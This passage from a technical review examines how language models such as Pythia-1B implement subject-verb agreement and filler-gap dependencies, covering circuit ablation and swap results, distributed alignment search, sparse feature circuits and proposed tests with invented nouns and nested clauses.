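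The single direction inside the head has been tested on fewer nouns. Yao and colleagues trained DAS on the discovery set and evaluated it on sentences with the same 16 nouns. Their held-out tests swapped the entire head, so they show that the head works for "lawyer", but not that the grammatical number of "lawyer" is encoded along the same direction. DAS could have fit the direction to its training words, so it would be worth rerunning the held-out swap with only the existing direction.

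### Word-specific storage before the circuit

The circuit begins after the first MLP block, which may be where the model builds the number feature. When Yao and colleagues ablated this block at the subject, the model's average loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82 nats, equivalent to cutting the verb's probability by more than half. Ablating the MLP block in layer 5 had almost no effect.

The result shows that the first block matters, but not that it computes whether the noun is singular or plural. The probability of "is" could fall because the model no longer predicts a verb at all, in which case "are" would fall too and the gap between them might stay the same. A more direct test would be to swap the block's output between "guard" and "guards" and measure that gap.

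Solinsky and Pakhomov found more direct evidence in Pythia-70M, which has several plural features at this early stage. Changing one in the first MLP block strongly affects the verb. Another in the same block appears mainly on plural nouns for animate beings. A third, in the token vectors, seems specific to plural nouns for humans, such as "children". So in that model at least, the early representation of number depends partly on the kind of noun.

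The nouns in the template tests all name people, so if Pythia-1B has a similar feature for human plurals, the circuit could use it for all of them, and the lexical split wouldn't reveal that. The Wikipedia results suggest that the head and the neurons after it don't depend on which early feature the noun's number came from, because "walls" works about as well as "lawyers".

All this is consistent with a circuit that uses a lookup table to find whether each noun is singular or plural, then passes that information to the verb in the same way for every noun.

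Another possibility is that the mechanism detects the ending "-s" rather than plurality. Every plural subject in the intervention tests has this ending, and so do most of those in the activation survey, because Yao and colleagues found about 350 of the 447 pairs by searching for it. Detecting either one would therefore look the same. The model's input is tokens, not letters, but token vectors can still contain information about spelling. Distinguishing the two would require plurals like "children" and singulars like "bus".

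### The same circuit in English and Spanish

Changing the language replaces nearly every word at once. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tried this with Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. Their English sentences were like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". For Spanish, they had GPT-4 suggest nouns and verbs, dropped any that the tokeniser split, and built sentences on the same pattern, such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era" ("The engineer who helped the singer was").

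They patched each head at the last position, separately for each language. The same head had the largest effect in both. It is also named L13H7 but is unrelated to the head in Pythia-1B. Its output differs between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction, and a neuron in the same layer's MLP block reads that direction. This neuron promotes plural verbs when it is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, for both the English and Spanish forms of "be" and "have".

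Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. When they subtracted the direction on sentences with plural subjects, it switched to singular verbs. Its other top predictions stayed mostly the same in both cases. Nothing specific to English words could explain this, so it is stronger evidence that the later part of the mechanism is general than the results on 13 new English nouns.

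The experiment shows less about the earlier part. The added direction replaces whatever the head would have picked up from the noun, so the experiment doesn't show how the model gets number from "ingeniero". The direction was also scaled to the length of the head's normal output, which is a strong intervention. Spanish marks number on several words, so in the plural version of the example the head could get it from any of "los", "ingenieros" and "ayudaron". The overlap between languages is also incomplete. The last MLP block contributes noticeably more in Spanish, and some of its neurons are specific to languages other than English.

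### Nonsense sentences, rare verbs and pseudowords

Earlier tests of agreement with strange words mostly measured behaviour. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, tested recurrent networks in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian on grammatical nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". Ideas don't usually sleep, so a model can't rely on that association to choose the plural verb. The networks still predicted agreement reliably, and in Italian they came close to human performance. But the sentences only combine real words in unfamiliar ways, and the networks had ample opportunity to learn in training whether those words were singular or plural.

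In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) studied how often a word must appear in training for a model to handle its subject-verb agreement. They trained BERT, a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word appeared in its training data. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into about 7.5 million nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect".

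BERT chose the wrong verb form in 15.6% of sentences whose subject and verb had occurred together in training, and in 17.6% of sentences whose subject and verb had not. A model that had only memorised pairs would get half of the second group wrong, so BERT had learned something general about agreement. But its accuracy also depended on the individual verb. Wei and colleagues trained nine more versions of BERT on data in which each form of 60 chosen verbs occurred between 1 and 10,000 times. The more often a verb occurred, the fewer errors BERT made with it. They estimate that BERT needs between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it is singular or plural.

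To find the source of these errors, they trained two probes. One used BERT's activations at the hidden verb to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, and the other predicted whether a given verb form was singular or plural. The second probe did badly on rare verbs, and the two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. This suggests that BERT was applying the agreement rule but failing because it had stored the wrong grammatical number for a rare verb, or none. This doesn't explain all the errors, because BERT also tended to choose the more common form of a verb when one form was much more common than the other, even though a probe could still tell the two apart.

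If Pythia-1B works in a similar way, a general circuit could sit between two steps that depend on individual words. The first would identify whether the noun is singular or plural, and the second would select a verb form, with some forms learned better than others. The results for the held-out verbs are consistent with this, since the gap shrank while sufficiency stayed the same. But they are a weak test, because all 36 verbs are as common as "go", "say" and "make".

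In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences to identify which words depend on which, using activations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They then tested the probes on English sentences in which they had replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, keeping the regular endings. One type of probe scored 15.4 percentage points lower on average on these sentences, but with BERT it still beat the best comparable baseline by 20.4 points.

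They did not conclude that the models encode less grammar than people had thought, because the probes were trained on real words and might have relied on their meaning. In that case the weakness would be in the probes, and the same problem can occur with a direction found by DAS.

### What a test with invented nouns would need

None of these studies intervenes on a circuit while the model processes an invented noun. To do this for Pythia-1B, a researcher would keep the circuit unchanged and put new kinds of subject into the original template. Each kind should differ from the familiar nouns in as few ways as possible.

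| Type of subject | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one token, plural in "-s" | lawyer / lawyers | Comparison group |
| Rare but real, split into several tokens | depends on the tokeniser | Splitting |
| Invented, split into as many tokens | tawyer / tawyers | Novelty |
| Familiar, plural without "-s" | child / children | Dependence on the ending |
| Same form in singular and plural | sheep / sheep | Number taken from context |

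Nouns are easy to invent by changing the first consonant of real words, which is how "tawyer" was made. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used such words to test whether models can form plurals in four languages, but did not look inside the models. As in any transfer test, the researcher should first check the model's own verb choices.

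Words split into several tokens are harder to test. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied cases where a model fails to put a word together from its pieces, such as "err" and "or". Replacing the output of an early attention layer with the output from a successful split moved the model's next predictions towards those it makes when the word is a single token. So early attention helps the model recognise split words. The circuit in Pythia-1B has no attention heads at the subject, because single-token nouns don't require them there. For "tawyers", the researcher would have to record the ten neurons at every piece of the noun, and intervene at the last piece if they activate only there.

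Nouns that don't change in the plural would test the lookup most directly. In "I saw three sheep. The sheep near the doctor" and "I saw one sheep. The sheep near the doctor", the subject is the same token, so the model can't look up its number and has to get it from the first sentence. If the ten neurons activate only in the plural version, they can respond to number that comes from context. If the neurons stay inactive but the model still gets the verb right, the circuit handles only nouns whose form shows their number. An invented noun with no plural ending, such as "plim", would also rule out effects of what the model knows about sheep.

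Another option is to avoid the tokeniser altogether. Kim and Lee (2026) did this for the choice between "a" and "an" in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, using three models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on about 9,000 token vectors to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound. Spelling and sound agreed in all the training words. They then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", and it got nearly all of them right. The same test, with "children" and "bus" as the exceptions, could show whether a direction for plural nouns represents number or only the final "-s".

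Kim and Lee next invented 500 tokens by drawing random vectors that resemble those of real words. They replaced each vector's component along the sound direction with a value they chose. As they increased this value, the models moved from "a" towards "an". The models had not been trained on these tokens, so they couldn't have memorised an article for them.

For agreement, the researcher would do this with a direction that separates plural from singular nouns, then swap and ablate the circuit. Because she would supply the number herself, the test couldn't show whether the model recognises "tawyers" as a plural. But if the ten neurons and the head carried the number of these tokens to the verb, that would show they don't need a stored entry for the particular noun.

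## Agreement across phrases and embedded clauses

Yao and colleagues found their Pythia-1B circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors". They then tested it on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and altered versions of the original template. The circuit worked about as well in almost all of them. But when they put an adverb such as "often" just before the verb, the circuit's effect on the verb fell by half.

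### What a relative clause changes

In "The guard that the doctor liked", a relative clause replaces "near the doctors". The clause changes the distance between the subject and the main verb and adds a second verb. An object relative like this one also adds a second subject ("doctor").

The relative clauses hardly test whether the attention head can fetch the subject's number from further back. In "The guard that liked the doctor", the model predicts the verb four tokens after the subject, and distances in the discovery set already ranged from three tokens ("near the doctors") to about six ("to the side of the doctors").

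An embedded clause adds a second subject, which makes it a harder test for the head. In "The guard near the doctors", only "guard" is a subject, so a head that attended to any subject would attend to the right noun. In "The guard that the doctor liked", "guard" and "doctor" are both subjects, so the same head would attend to both.

The second verb matters most in object relatives, where it comes last. The model predicts the main verb at "liked", whereas in the discovery set it always predicted it at a noun. This tests whether the eight prediction neurons respond to number only at nouns. In a subject relative like "The guard that liked the doctor", the last word is still a noun.

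None of these changes can affect how the ten subject neurons respond, because a position receives no information from later words. The relative-clause tests therefore mostly test the head and the prediction neurons.

### Results for new structures

Yao and colleagues ablated and swapped the whole circuit in each type of sentence. The gaps in this table are for the base sentence, before any intervention.

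| Sentence type | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (discovery template) | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Subject alone | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The walls of the nave | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

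The circuit scored higher on subject relatives than on the sentences used to find it, and only slightly lower on object relatives. So the head can pick out "guard" even when "doctor" is also a subject, and the circuit still works when the last word is a verb.

However, the second noun in these relative clauses is always singular, so the tests include "The guards that the doctor liked" but not "The guard that the doctors liked". The missing combination is probably harder, judging by results for prepositional phrases. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, measured how much a misleading noun raises the probability of the wrong verb in eleven transformers. In sentences like "The slogan on the posters were", the plural "posters" made the wrong verb about five times as probable as it was after "poster". A singular noun after a plural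 subject made the wrong verb only about 1.3 times as probable.

The verbs inside the clauses are all in the past tense. "Liked" has the same form after singular and plural subjects, so the model can't use it as a clue to the subject's number. In "The guards that like the doctor", "like" would also show that "guards" is plural. The drawback of the past tense is that the model never has to handle two agreeing verbs in one sentence, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims".

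The circuit's lowest necessity was for the subject alone, where the model predicts the verb at the subject itself. The noun's number is already there, so it can influence the verb without passing through the head, and to some extent it does:

gap after ablation = 6.49 × (1 − 0.67) = 2.1

With the circuit ablated, the right verb is still more than eight times as probable as the wrong one in the short sentences, compared with only about twice as probable in the original sentences. But the circuit still accounts for two thirds of the preference in the short sentences, so it must do more than carry information from one word to another. The head can read from its own position, and it may help turn a noun's number into a preference between verb forms.

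### Swapping activations between structures

High scores in each structure don't prove that the circuit works the same way in all of them. The head might encode "plural" in one way after a prepositional phrase and in another after a relative clause. Swaps between two sentences with the same structure would still succeed, because their encodings would match.

Yao and colleagues tested this by copying the circuit's activations from one type of sentence into another. For example, they might copy activations from "The farmers that liked the pilot" into "The guard near the doctors". The subjects always differed in number, but the pairs were otherwise random, so the nouns usually differed too. The table shows sufficiency for three sources of activations.

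| Sentence being changed | From a prepositional-phrase sentence | From a subject relative | From a subject alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 59% |
| Subject relative | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Object relative | 72% | 82% | 53% |
| Subject alone | 85% | 93% | 78% |

Activations from object relatives also worked well, reaching 95% in prepositional-phrase sentences and 90% in sentences with the subject alone. This is the best evidence that the circuit works across sentence structures, because the later parts of the model can respond correctly only if both structures encode number in much the same way.

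Relative clauses have a larger gap than prepositional phrases (4.48 against 3.48), so their activations probably carry a stronger number signal than the model normally produces in a prepositional-phrase sentence. The 97% therefore doesn't mean that the circuit is nearly complete. The scores in the opposite direction are correspondingly lower, at 78% and 72%.

Activations from the subject alone had much less effect, although the model's preference was strongest in those sentences. The subject neurons respond to "The guards" in the same way whatever follows, so the weaker effect must come from the head or the prediction neurons. This fits the ablation result, because if some of the number information bypasses the circuit when the subject is the last word, copying the circuit's activations won't transfer it.

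### The adverb failure

Yao and colleagues also made six changes to the original template and swapped the circuit's activations within each new version.

| Change | Example | Gap before swap | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | −2.30 | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 3.26 | −2.18 | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 3.08 | −2.34 | 86% |
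| Two adjectives before the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 3.11 | −2.43 | 88% |
| Opening word or phrase | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 3.00 | −1.88 | 81% |
| Opening phrase of place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 4.33 | −3.02 | 85% |
| Adverb after the second noun | The guard near the doctors often | 3.70 | 0.56 | 42% |

Words added before the subject can affect the subject neurons, so they test something that a relative clause can't. The results show that the circuit doesn't depend on the subject being the second word or coming straight after "the". As with the new nouns, though, the swap included the head, so the results don't show that the subject neurons themselves still work normally.

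Adding the adverb was the only change that stopped the swap from reversing the model's choice. After the swap, the right verb was still about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Before the swap, the model preferred the right verb slightly more strongly than it did without the adverb, so the circuit failed to transfer even though the model could handle these sentences.

The test verbs produce unusual English, such as "The guard near the doctors often is", but an improbable verb alone isn't enough to make the circuit fail, because the circuit transferred to less probable verbs in the original template.

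Yao and colleagues suggest that the prediction neurons may work only after noun phrases such as "the doctors". They propose keeping the earlier parts of the circuit fixed and searching for other neurons that do the same job after an adverb. This explanation doesn't fit well with the object relatives, which end in a verb like "liked" and still gave a sufficiency of 80%. The neurons might instead work at the end of any phrase or clause that modifies the subject, which would exclude an adverb like "often" because it belongs with the verb that follows.

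Even then, the prediction neurons are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the original sentences, swapping the head alone gave a sufficiency of 68%, since neurons outside the circuit can also respond to the head's output. If the head still carried the subject's number after an adverb and only the neurons responding to it changed, those neurons would also respond to the swapped head, and sufficiency should stay around 68%. Instead it dropped to 42%, which suggests that some of the number information reaches the verb by another route.

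The subject's number may reach the adverb through the second noun. The model may already have the number at "doctors", where it would have predicted the verb if there were no adverb, and another head could then copy it to "often". The swap changes the head's output only at "often", so it could leave the information at "doctors" intact. A researcher could test this by swapping the head alone in sentences with adverbs, and then scoring all 128 heads again at the adverb. If L13 H7 still scored around 67%, as it did in the original search, the proposed search for new prediction neurons would be the right next step. If another head scored highest, that search would target the wrong part of the model.

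### Features shared between constructions

Another way to compare structures is to search for a circuit in each one separately and see how much the results overlap. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this in Pythia-70M for four types of agreement:

- simple agreement, as in "The parents are"
- agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars have"
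- agreement across a relative clause, where the main verb "does" follows "The athlete that the managers like"
- agreement within a relative clause, where "like" follows "The athlete that the managers"

They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. If x is an activation, the autoencoder gives

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most f values are zero for any given word. Marks and colleagues then estimated how much each feature affects the choice of verb, and kept the features whose effect was above a threshold.

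The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause shared over 85% of their features. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the phrase or clause, at words like "near" and "that". Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the phrase or clause, where other features promote singular or plural verbs. Many of the features that detect the start are the same for both structures, so the model seems to treat "near the cars" and "that the managers like" as the same kind of interruption at that point.

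Agreement within the relative clause works differently. In "The athlete that the managers", the subject "managers" comes right before its verb, and the circuit resembles the one for simple agreement. Features that detect the noun's number feed features that promote the matching verb, with no need to carry the number across a phrase. The mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether something separates the subject from its verb, not on whether the verb is inside a clause.

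These sentences include the case that is missing from the Pythia-1B tests, with a plural noun inside the clause and a present-tense verb that agrees with it. But the overlap of 85% covers only part of what the model does. Marks and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside a circuit is set to its average:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

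Here m is the model's average preference for the right verb when only the named parts are left intact. For agreement across a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand. This circuit had 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. The less important features they left out might overlap less. They also used a higher threshold for the simple and within-clause circuits than for the other two, which makes the overlap between the two groups harder to interpret.

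Marks and colleagues found that the parts of a circuit in the early layers typically deal with specific tokens. The words in their test sentences didn't always match those in the discovery set, so they saw no reason to expect these early parts to generalise and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards (counting from zero). As in the Pythia-1B study, the score used as evidence for a general circuit excludes the part of the model where word-specific storage is most likely.

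### Earlier evidence that structure matters

Before researchers had feature circuits, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) measured how much individual neurons in several pretrained models contribute to agreement, in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. The models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures, and appeared to have two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence. Marks and colleagues, who adapted their sentences from this study, note that their results agree with it. Finlayson and colleagues suggested two next steps, intervening on groups of neurons and attention heads and studying how specific verbs affect the mechanism. Researchers have been slow to take up the first suggestion. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies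 of mechanisms shared between constructions have mostly compared token positions and left individual heads largely unexplored.

In recurrent networks, a circuit can pass several structural tests and still fail on a more complex sentence. These networks read one word at a time and keep a running memory. In 2019, Lakretz and others studied one with 1,300 units, using sentences such as "The boy near the car smiles". Ablating one unit pushed the network's accuracy towards chance when the subject was singular, and ablating another did so when it was plural. Other units also stored number, but they switched to the number of each new noun or verb, so they were useful only when nothing separated the subject from its verb. The same split between adjacent and separated subjects later appeared in transformers.

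The two units also tracked the subject's number across relative clauses. But because so few units store number over a distance, they can track only one subject at a time. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, used this limit to predict a failure in sentences such as "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". The network has to store the plural number of "boys" until it reaches "know", and the singular number of "father" across "under the tree". If "boys" already occupies the long-distance units, the network should get "watches" wrong and "know" right.

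Tests on an Italian network first confirmed that a small set of units carries grammatical number. The network handled the outer verb but scored below chance on the inner one when the dependency was long. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance. A test with only one long dependency would have missed the network's failure on the inner verb.

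A transformer doesn't have the same bottleneck, because attention can read from every earlier word. L13 H7 produces a new output at each position, so in principle it could read from "father" when the model predicts "watches" and from "boys" when it predicts "know". The hard part is attending to the right subject each time. The relative-clause tests on Pythia-1B cover only the outer verb, so they don't show whether the head makes this switch.

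The inner verb should be tested separately, because models seem to differ more on it. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested their eleven models on sentences like "The marines who the officer wants to promote". On average, the models strongly preferred the correct form of "wants". But the effect of changing "marine" to "marines" varied between models and was sometimes the opposite of what theories of agreement errors predict. The effects were much more consistent for sentences with prepositional phrases. The study examined only the models' predictions and did not include Pythia, but a circuit for the inner verb in one model may still be a poor guide to the circuit in another.

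### How much embedding has been tested

Circuit tests of agreement in transformers have used at most one relative clause, with no further phrase or clause inside it. One other study tested sentences with two nouns between the subject and the verb. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a search to select neurons within one layer of GPT-2 Small whose combined output separates singular from plural subjects. They used sentences with one distracting noun, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", and found a circuit in an attention block in the middle of the model. Ablating this circuit substantially reduced agreement accuracy on new sentences with one or two distracting nouns. Ablating random sets of the same number of neurons did not reduce accuracy.

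This is a useful extension, but adding a second noun doesn't necessarily add a second level of embedding. The method also failed to find an agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium, so the result may not hold even for a larger model of the same family. None of these studies intervenes on a transformer's agreement circuit when one relative clause contains another, as in "The guard that the doctor that the pilot knew liked".

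The Pythia-1B circuit also hasn't been tested on new words and new structures together in a controlled way. The relative clauses use the same 16 subjects as the discovery set, and the 13 new subjects appear only with prepositional phrases. The Wikipedia sentences come closest, because a few have a new subject followed by a shortened relative clause that begins with a participle, as in "The tactics employed by the Anzac Mounted Division". But none has a full relative clause with its own subject and tensed verb, and Yao and colleagues report only an average over all 80 sentences.

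Given the existing results, the circuit is fairly unlikely to fail on sentences that combine new words with a relative clause. It handles "The nurse near the doctors", and the activations at "nurse" don't depend on what follows. It would fail on "The nurse that the doctor liked" only if the head treated "nurse" differently from "guard" when a relative clause followed. The swaps between structures make this less plausible, because they show that the model encodes number in nearly the same way in both.

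A test using existing materials could still settle the question. A researcher would put the 13 new subjects into the object-relative template with present-tense verbs inside the clause, making the inner noun singular in half of the sentences and plural in the other half, as in "The nurse that the doctors like". She would then swap the frozen circuit at the main verb, test the inner verb separately, and report a score for each noun. If sufficiency at the main verb stayed near 80% with singular inner nouns but fell with plural ones, the problem would be interference from the second subject rather than the new vocabulary.

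## Transfer between questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap constructions

In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes before it, leaving the usual place for an object empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has the same gap, with "the gazelle" as the filler. A model that detects fillers should predict a full stop after "I know who the man liked" and an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked".

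Filler-gap sentences are a harder test of abstraction than agreement sentences. Every agreement sentence has a subject and a verb that matches it in number, so the same cues are always available. Filler-gap constructions have less in common, since the filler may be "who", "what" or "the gazelle", and the gap may come before a full stop, a question mark or another verb. If an intervention learned from questions also works on the gazelle sentence, the model must represent something the two constructions share. Many linguistic theories predict a shared structure, but each construction has its own properties, so a model could plausibly learn them separately.

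### One-dimensional DAS, step by step

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, searched for a shared representation with distributed alignment search (DAS). Yao and colleagues had used DAS inside a single attention head. Boguraev and colleagues applied its simplest form, which swaps one number between two sentences, to the whole residual stream:

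1. Choose a layer and a position, such as the position of "who" or "that".
2. Run the model on a base sentence, "I know that the man liked", and save the residual stream at that point as the vector b. Do the same for a source sentence, "I know who the man liked", to get s.
3. Start with a random direction a, a vector of length 1 with as many entries as b and s.
4. Run the base sentence again, replacing b with b + (s·a − b·a)a.
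5. Adjust a so that the source sentence's next word, here the full stop, becomes more probable. Leave the model's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

The product s·a, found by multiplying the matching entries of s and a and adding the results, measures how far s extends in the direction a, and b·a does the same for b. The formula replaces the base sentence's value along a with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. As an invented example, suppose b = (1, 2), s = (8, 3) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 2.2 and s·a = 7.2, a difference of 5, so the new vector is (1, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 6), whose value along a is 7.2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, which means patching along learned directions instead of the model's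 own units.

DAS finds a direction in the residual stream that represents a variable, in this case whether there is a filler. It doesn't identify which heads or MLP blocks put the information there, so it doesn't produce a circuit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* points out that two constructions could rely on different heads and still produce similar residual streams.

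A direction can change a model's output without being one that the model uses. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with other ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. In Pythia-1B, DAS had an average effect of 10.74 on their scale, against 3.66 for a linear probe. But DAS could make the model produce arbitrary pairings of input and output. After they adjusted for this, the probe scored 4.24 and DAS scored 3.34.

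The variable may also be built from representations of individual words. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, reports a perfect alignment for whether one word implies another, the task for which the term "lexical memorisation" was coined. The paper also shows that the aligned representation could be split into separate representations of each word.

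### Seven constructions and two controls

Boguraev and colleagues wrote templates for seven constructions. The model has to predict the last word or punctuation mark of each sentence in the table.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
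| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

They trained directions in Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer and at each position from the filler to the verb. They trained some directions on one construction and others on all but one, then tested the latter on the construction left out. Each training set had 400 sentences. None of these sentences appeared in the evaluation set, but both sets came from the same templates, so the same words could appear in both.

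They scored each swap with a measure from Arora and colleagues. In terms of the agreement gap defined earlier, with the two possible next words in place of the two verb forms, it is

score = G_base − G_swapped

This is the numerator of sufficiency. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. With natural logarithms, each extra point multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 2.7. For each position, they kept the best score from any layer.

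The first control was subject-verb agreement, as in "The boys that the man liked are", where the model carries information over a similar distance. The second had no filler but used the same next words as the filler-gap sentences, with a full stop after "ran" and "him" after "liked". This control matters most at the verb, where a direction might encode only whether the next word is a full stop or "him". Before the verb, the two sentences in each pair don't differ in any relevant way, so swapping there should have little effect whatever the direction encodes.

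In one-clause sentences, directions worked on constructions left out of their training, scoring significantly higher than both controls at every position in all three models. This is good evidence that the models' representations of fillers are partly shared across constructions. The second control makes it unlikely that the next words alone explain this transfer.

The amount of transfer depends on where the swap happens. Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of directions trained on six constructions at once. Its coefficients for the 1.4-billion-parameter model imply the following average scores. "Animacy" is whether the filler refers to a living being.

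| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Moving to a new construction halves the score at the filler but lowers it by less than one point at the verb, which isn't a statistically significant difference. So the constructions look most alike at the verb, just before the model predicts the next word, and least alike at the filler.

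### Frequent and rare constructions

Boguraev and colleagues also measured how well each construction's direction worked on each of the others. Directions learned from frequent constructions tended to work on other constructions, while rare constructions tended to be affected by directions learned from others. In a sample of 16,622 English sentences from the web, they counted 308 embedded questions but only 6 pseudo-clefts. They suggest that common constructions occur often enough in training for the model to develop robust mechanisms, which it then reuses for similar but rarer constructions.

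Relative clauses and topicalisation don't follow the frequency trend. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction, with 504 examples, but their directions transferred poorly. Topicalisation was as rare as the pseudo-cleft but responded poorly to directions from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both results to grammar, because these two constructions share few grammatical properties with the others. This is plausible, and their regressions show more transfer between constructions that share such properties. But with only seven constructions, two of them exceptions, the effect of frequency is uncertain.

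### What matching animacy could mean

Switching between people and things lowered the score at every position, even though animacy shouldn't affect the structure of these sentences. "I know who the man liked" and "I know what the man built", for example, have the same filler-gap dependency. At the verb, switching animacy had a far larger effect than switching constructions.

Boguraev and colleagues read this as possible evidence of lexical boost, a term from research on how people process sentences. People process a sentence more easily after one with the same structure, and more easily still if the two share words. By analogy, the model's filler-gap mechanism would be general but work better when the words match.

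The templates change several things along with animacy. "Who" becomes "what", "liked" becomes "built", and the expected object changes from "him" to "it". At the verb, a direction trained to replace "him" with a full stop is therefore tested on replacing "it" with a full stop. Some of the drop of more than four points could come from this change in output words rather than from how the model represents the filler.

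At the filler, the model could be sensitive to the word "who", which would tie the mechanism to a particular word, or to the fact that the filler is a person, which would tie it to a class of words. Clefts could help separate the two, because their fillers are ordinary nouns like "the boy" and "the chair". If matching animacy still helped a direction transfer from questions to clefts, a shared "who" couldn't be the reason. But the published regression pools all the constructions, so it doesn't isolate this case.

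A cleaner test would compare "I know which boys the man liked" with "I know which chairs the man liked". Both use the same question word and verb, and the matching sentence without a filler can use "them" for either noun. If transfer between the two were still weak, the cause would have to be the particular nouns or their animacy, and a researcher could tell these apart by trying new nouns for people.

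### Shared heads and a new vocabulary

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* addresses the vocabulary problem more directly. It uses the same seven constructions with a much larger word list, including several fillers and several possible next words for each construction. On one test set, which shares no vocabulary with the DAS training data, the DAS results fluctuated considerably, while those of ordinary activation patching stayed consistent.

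Activation patching involves no training, so the contrast suggests that at least some failures on new words come from the learned direction and not from the model. The animacy effect could also come from the learned direction, since a direction trained only on "who" and "him" may have fitted those particular words.

Patching showed that the heads contributing most at the last word in Pythia-1B were L7 H5, L7 H6 and L9 H2, and they were largely the same for all seven constructions. They don't include L13 H7, the main head in the same model's agreement circuit. MLP blocks process the filler in early layers, these heads move the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a choice of next word. Naturally occurring sentences showed the same trend. Amplifying the identified components also made the model more accurate on tests of which sentences are grammatical.

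Words like "any" need a suitable context, such as a negation ("No student has liked any" but not "The student has liked any"). The same method found no single mechanism for these words, and different components mattered in different contexts. This makes the result for fillers more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't find shared heads everywhere.

### From one clause to two

A filler can also be far from its gap. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", in the second clause. Boguraev and colleagues tested whether directions trained on one-clause sentences still worked in sentences like this. They applied the directions for "the", the noun and the verb in each clause, then compared the scores with those of directions trained on two-clause sentences.

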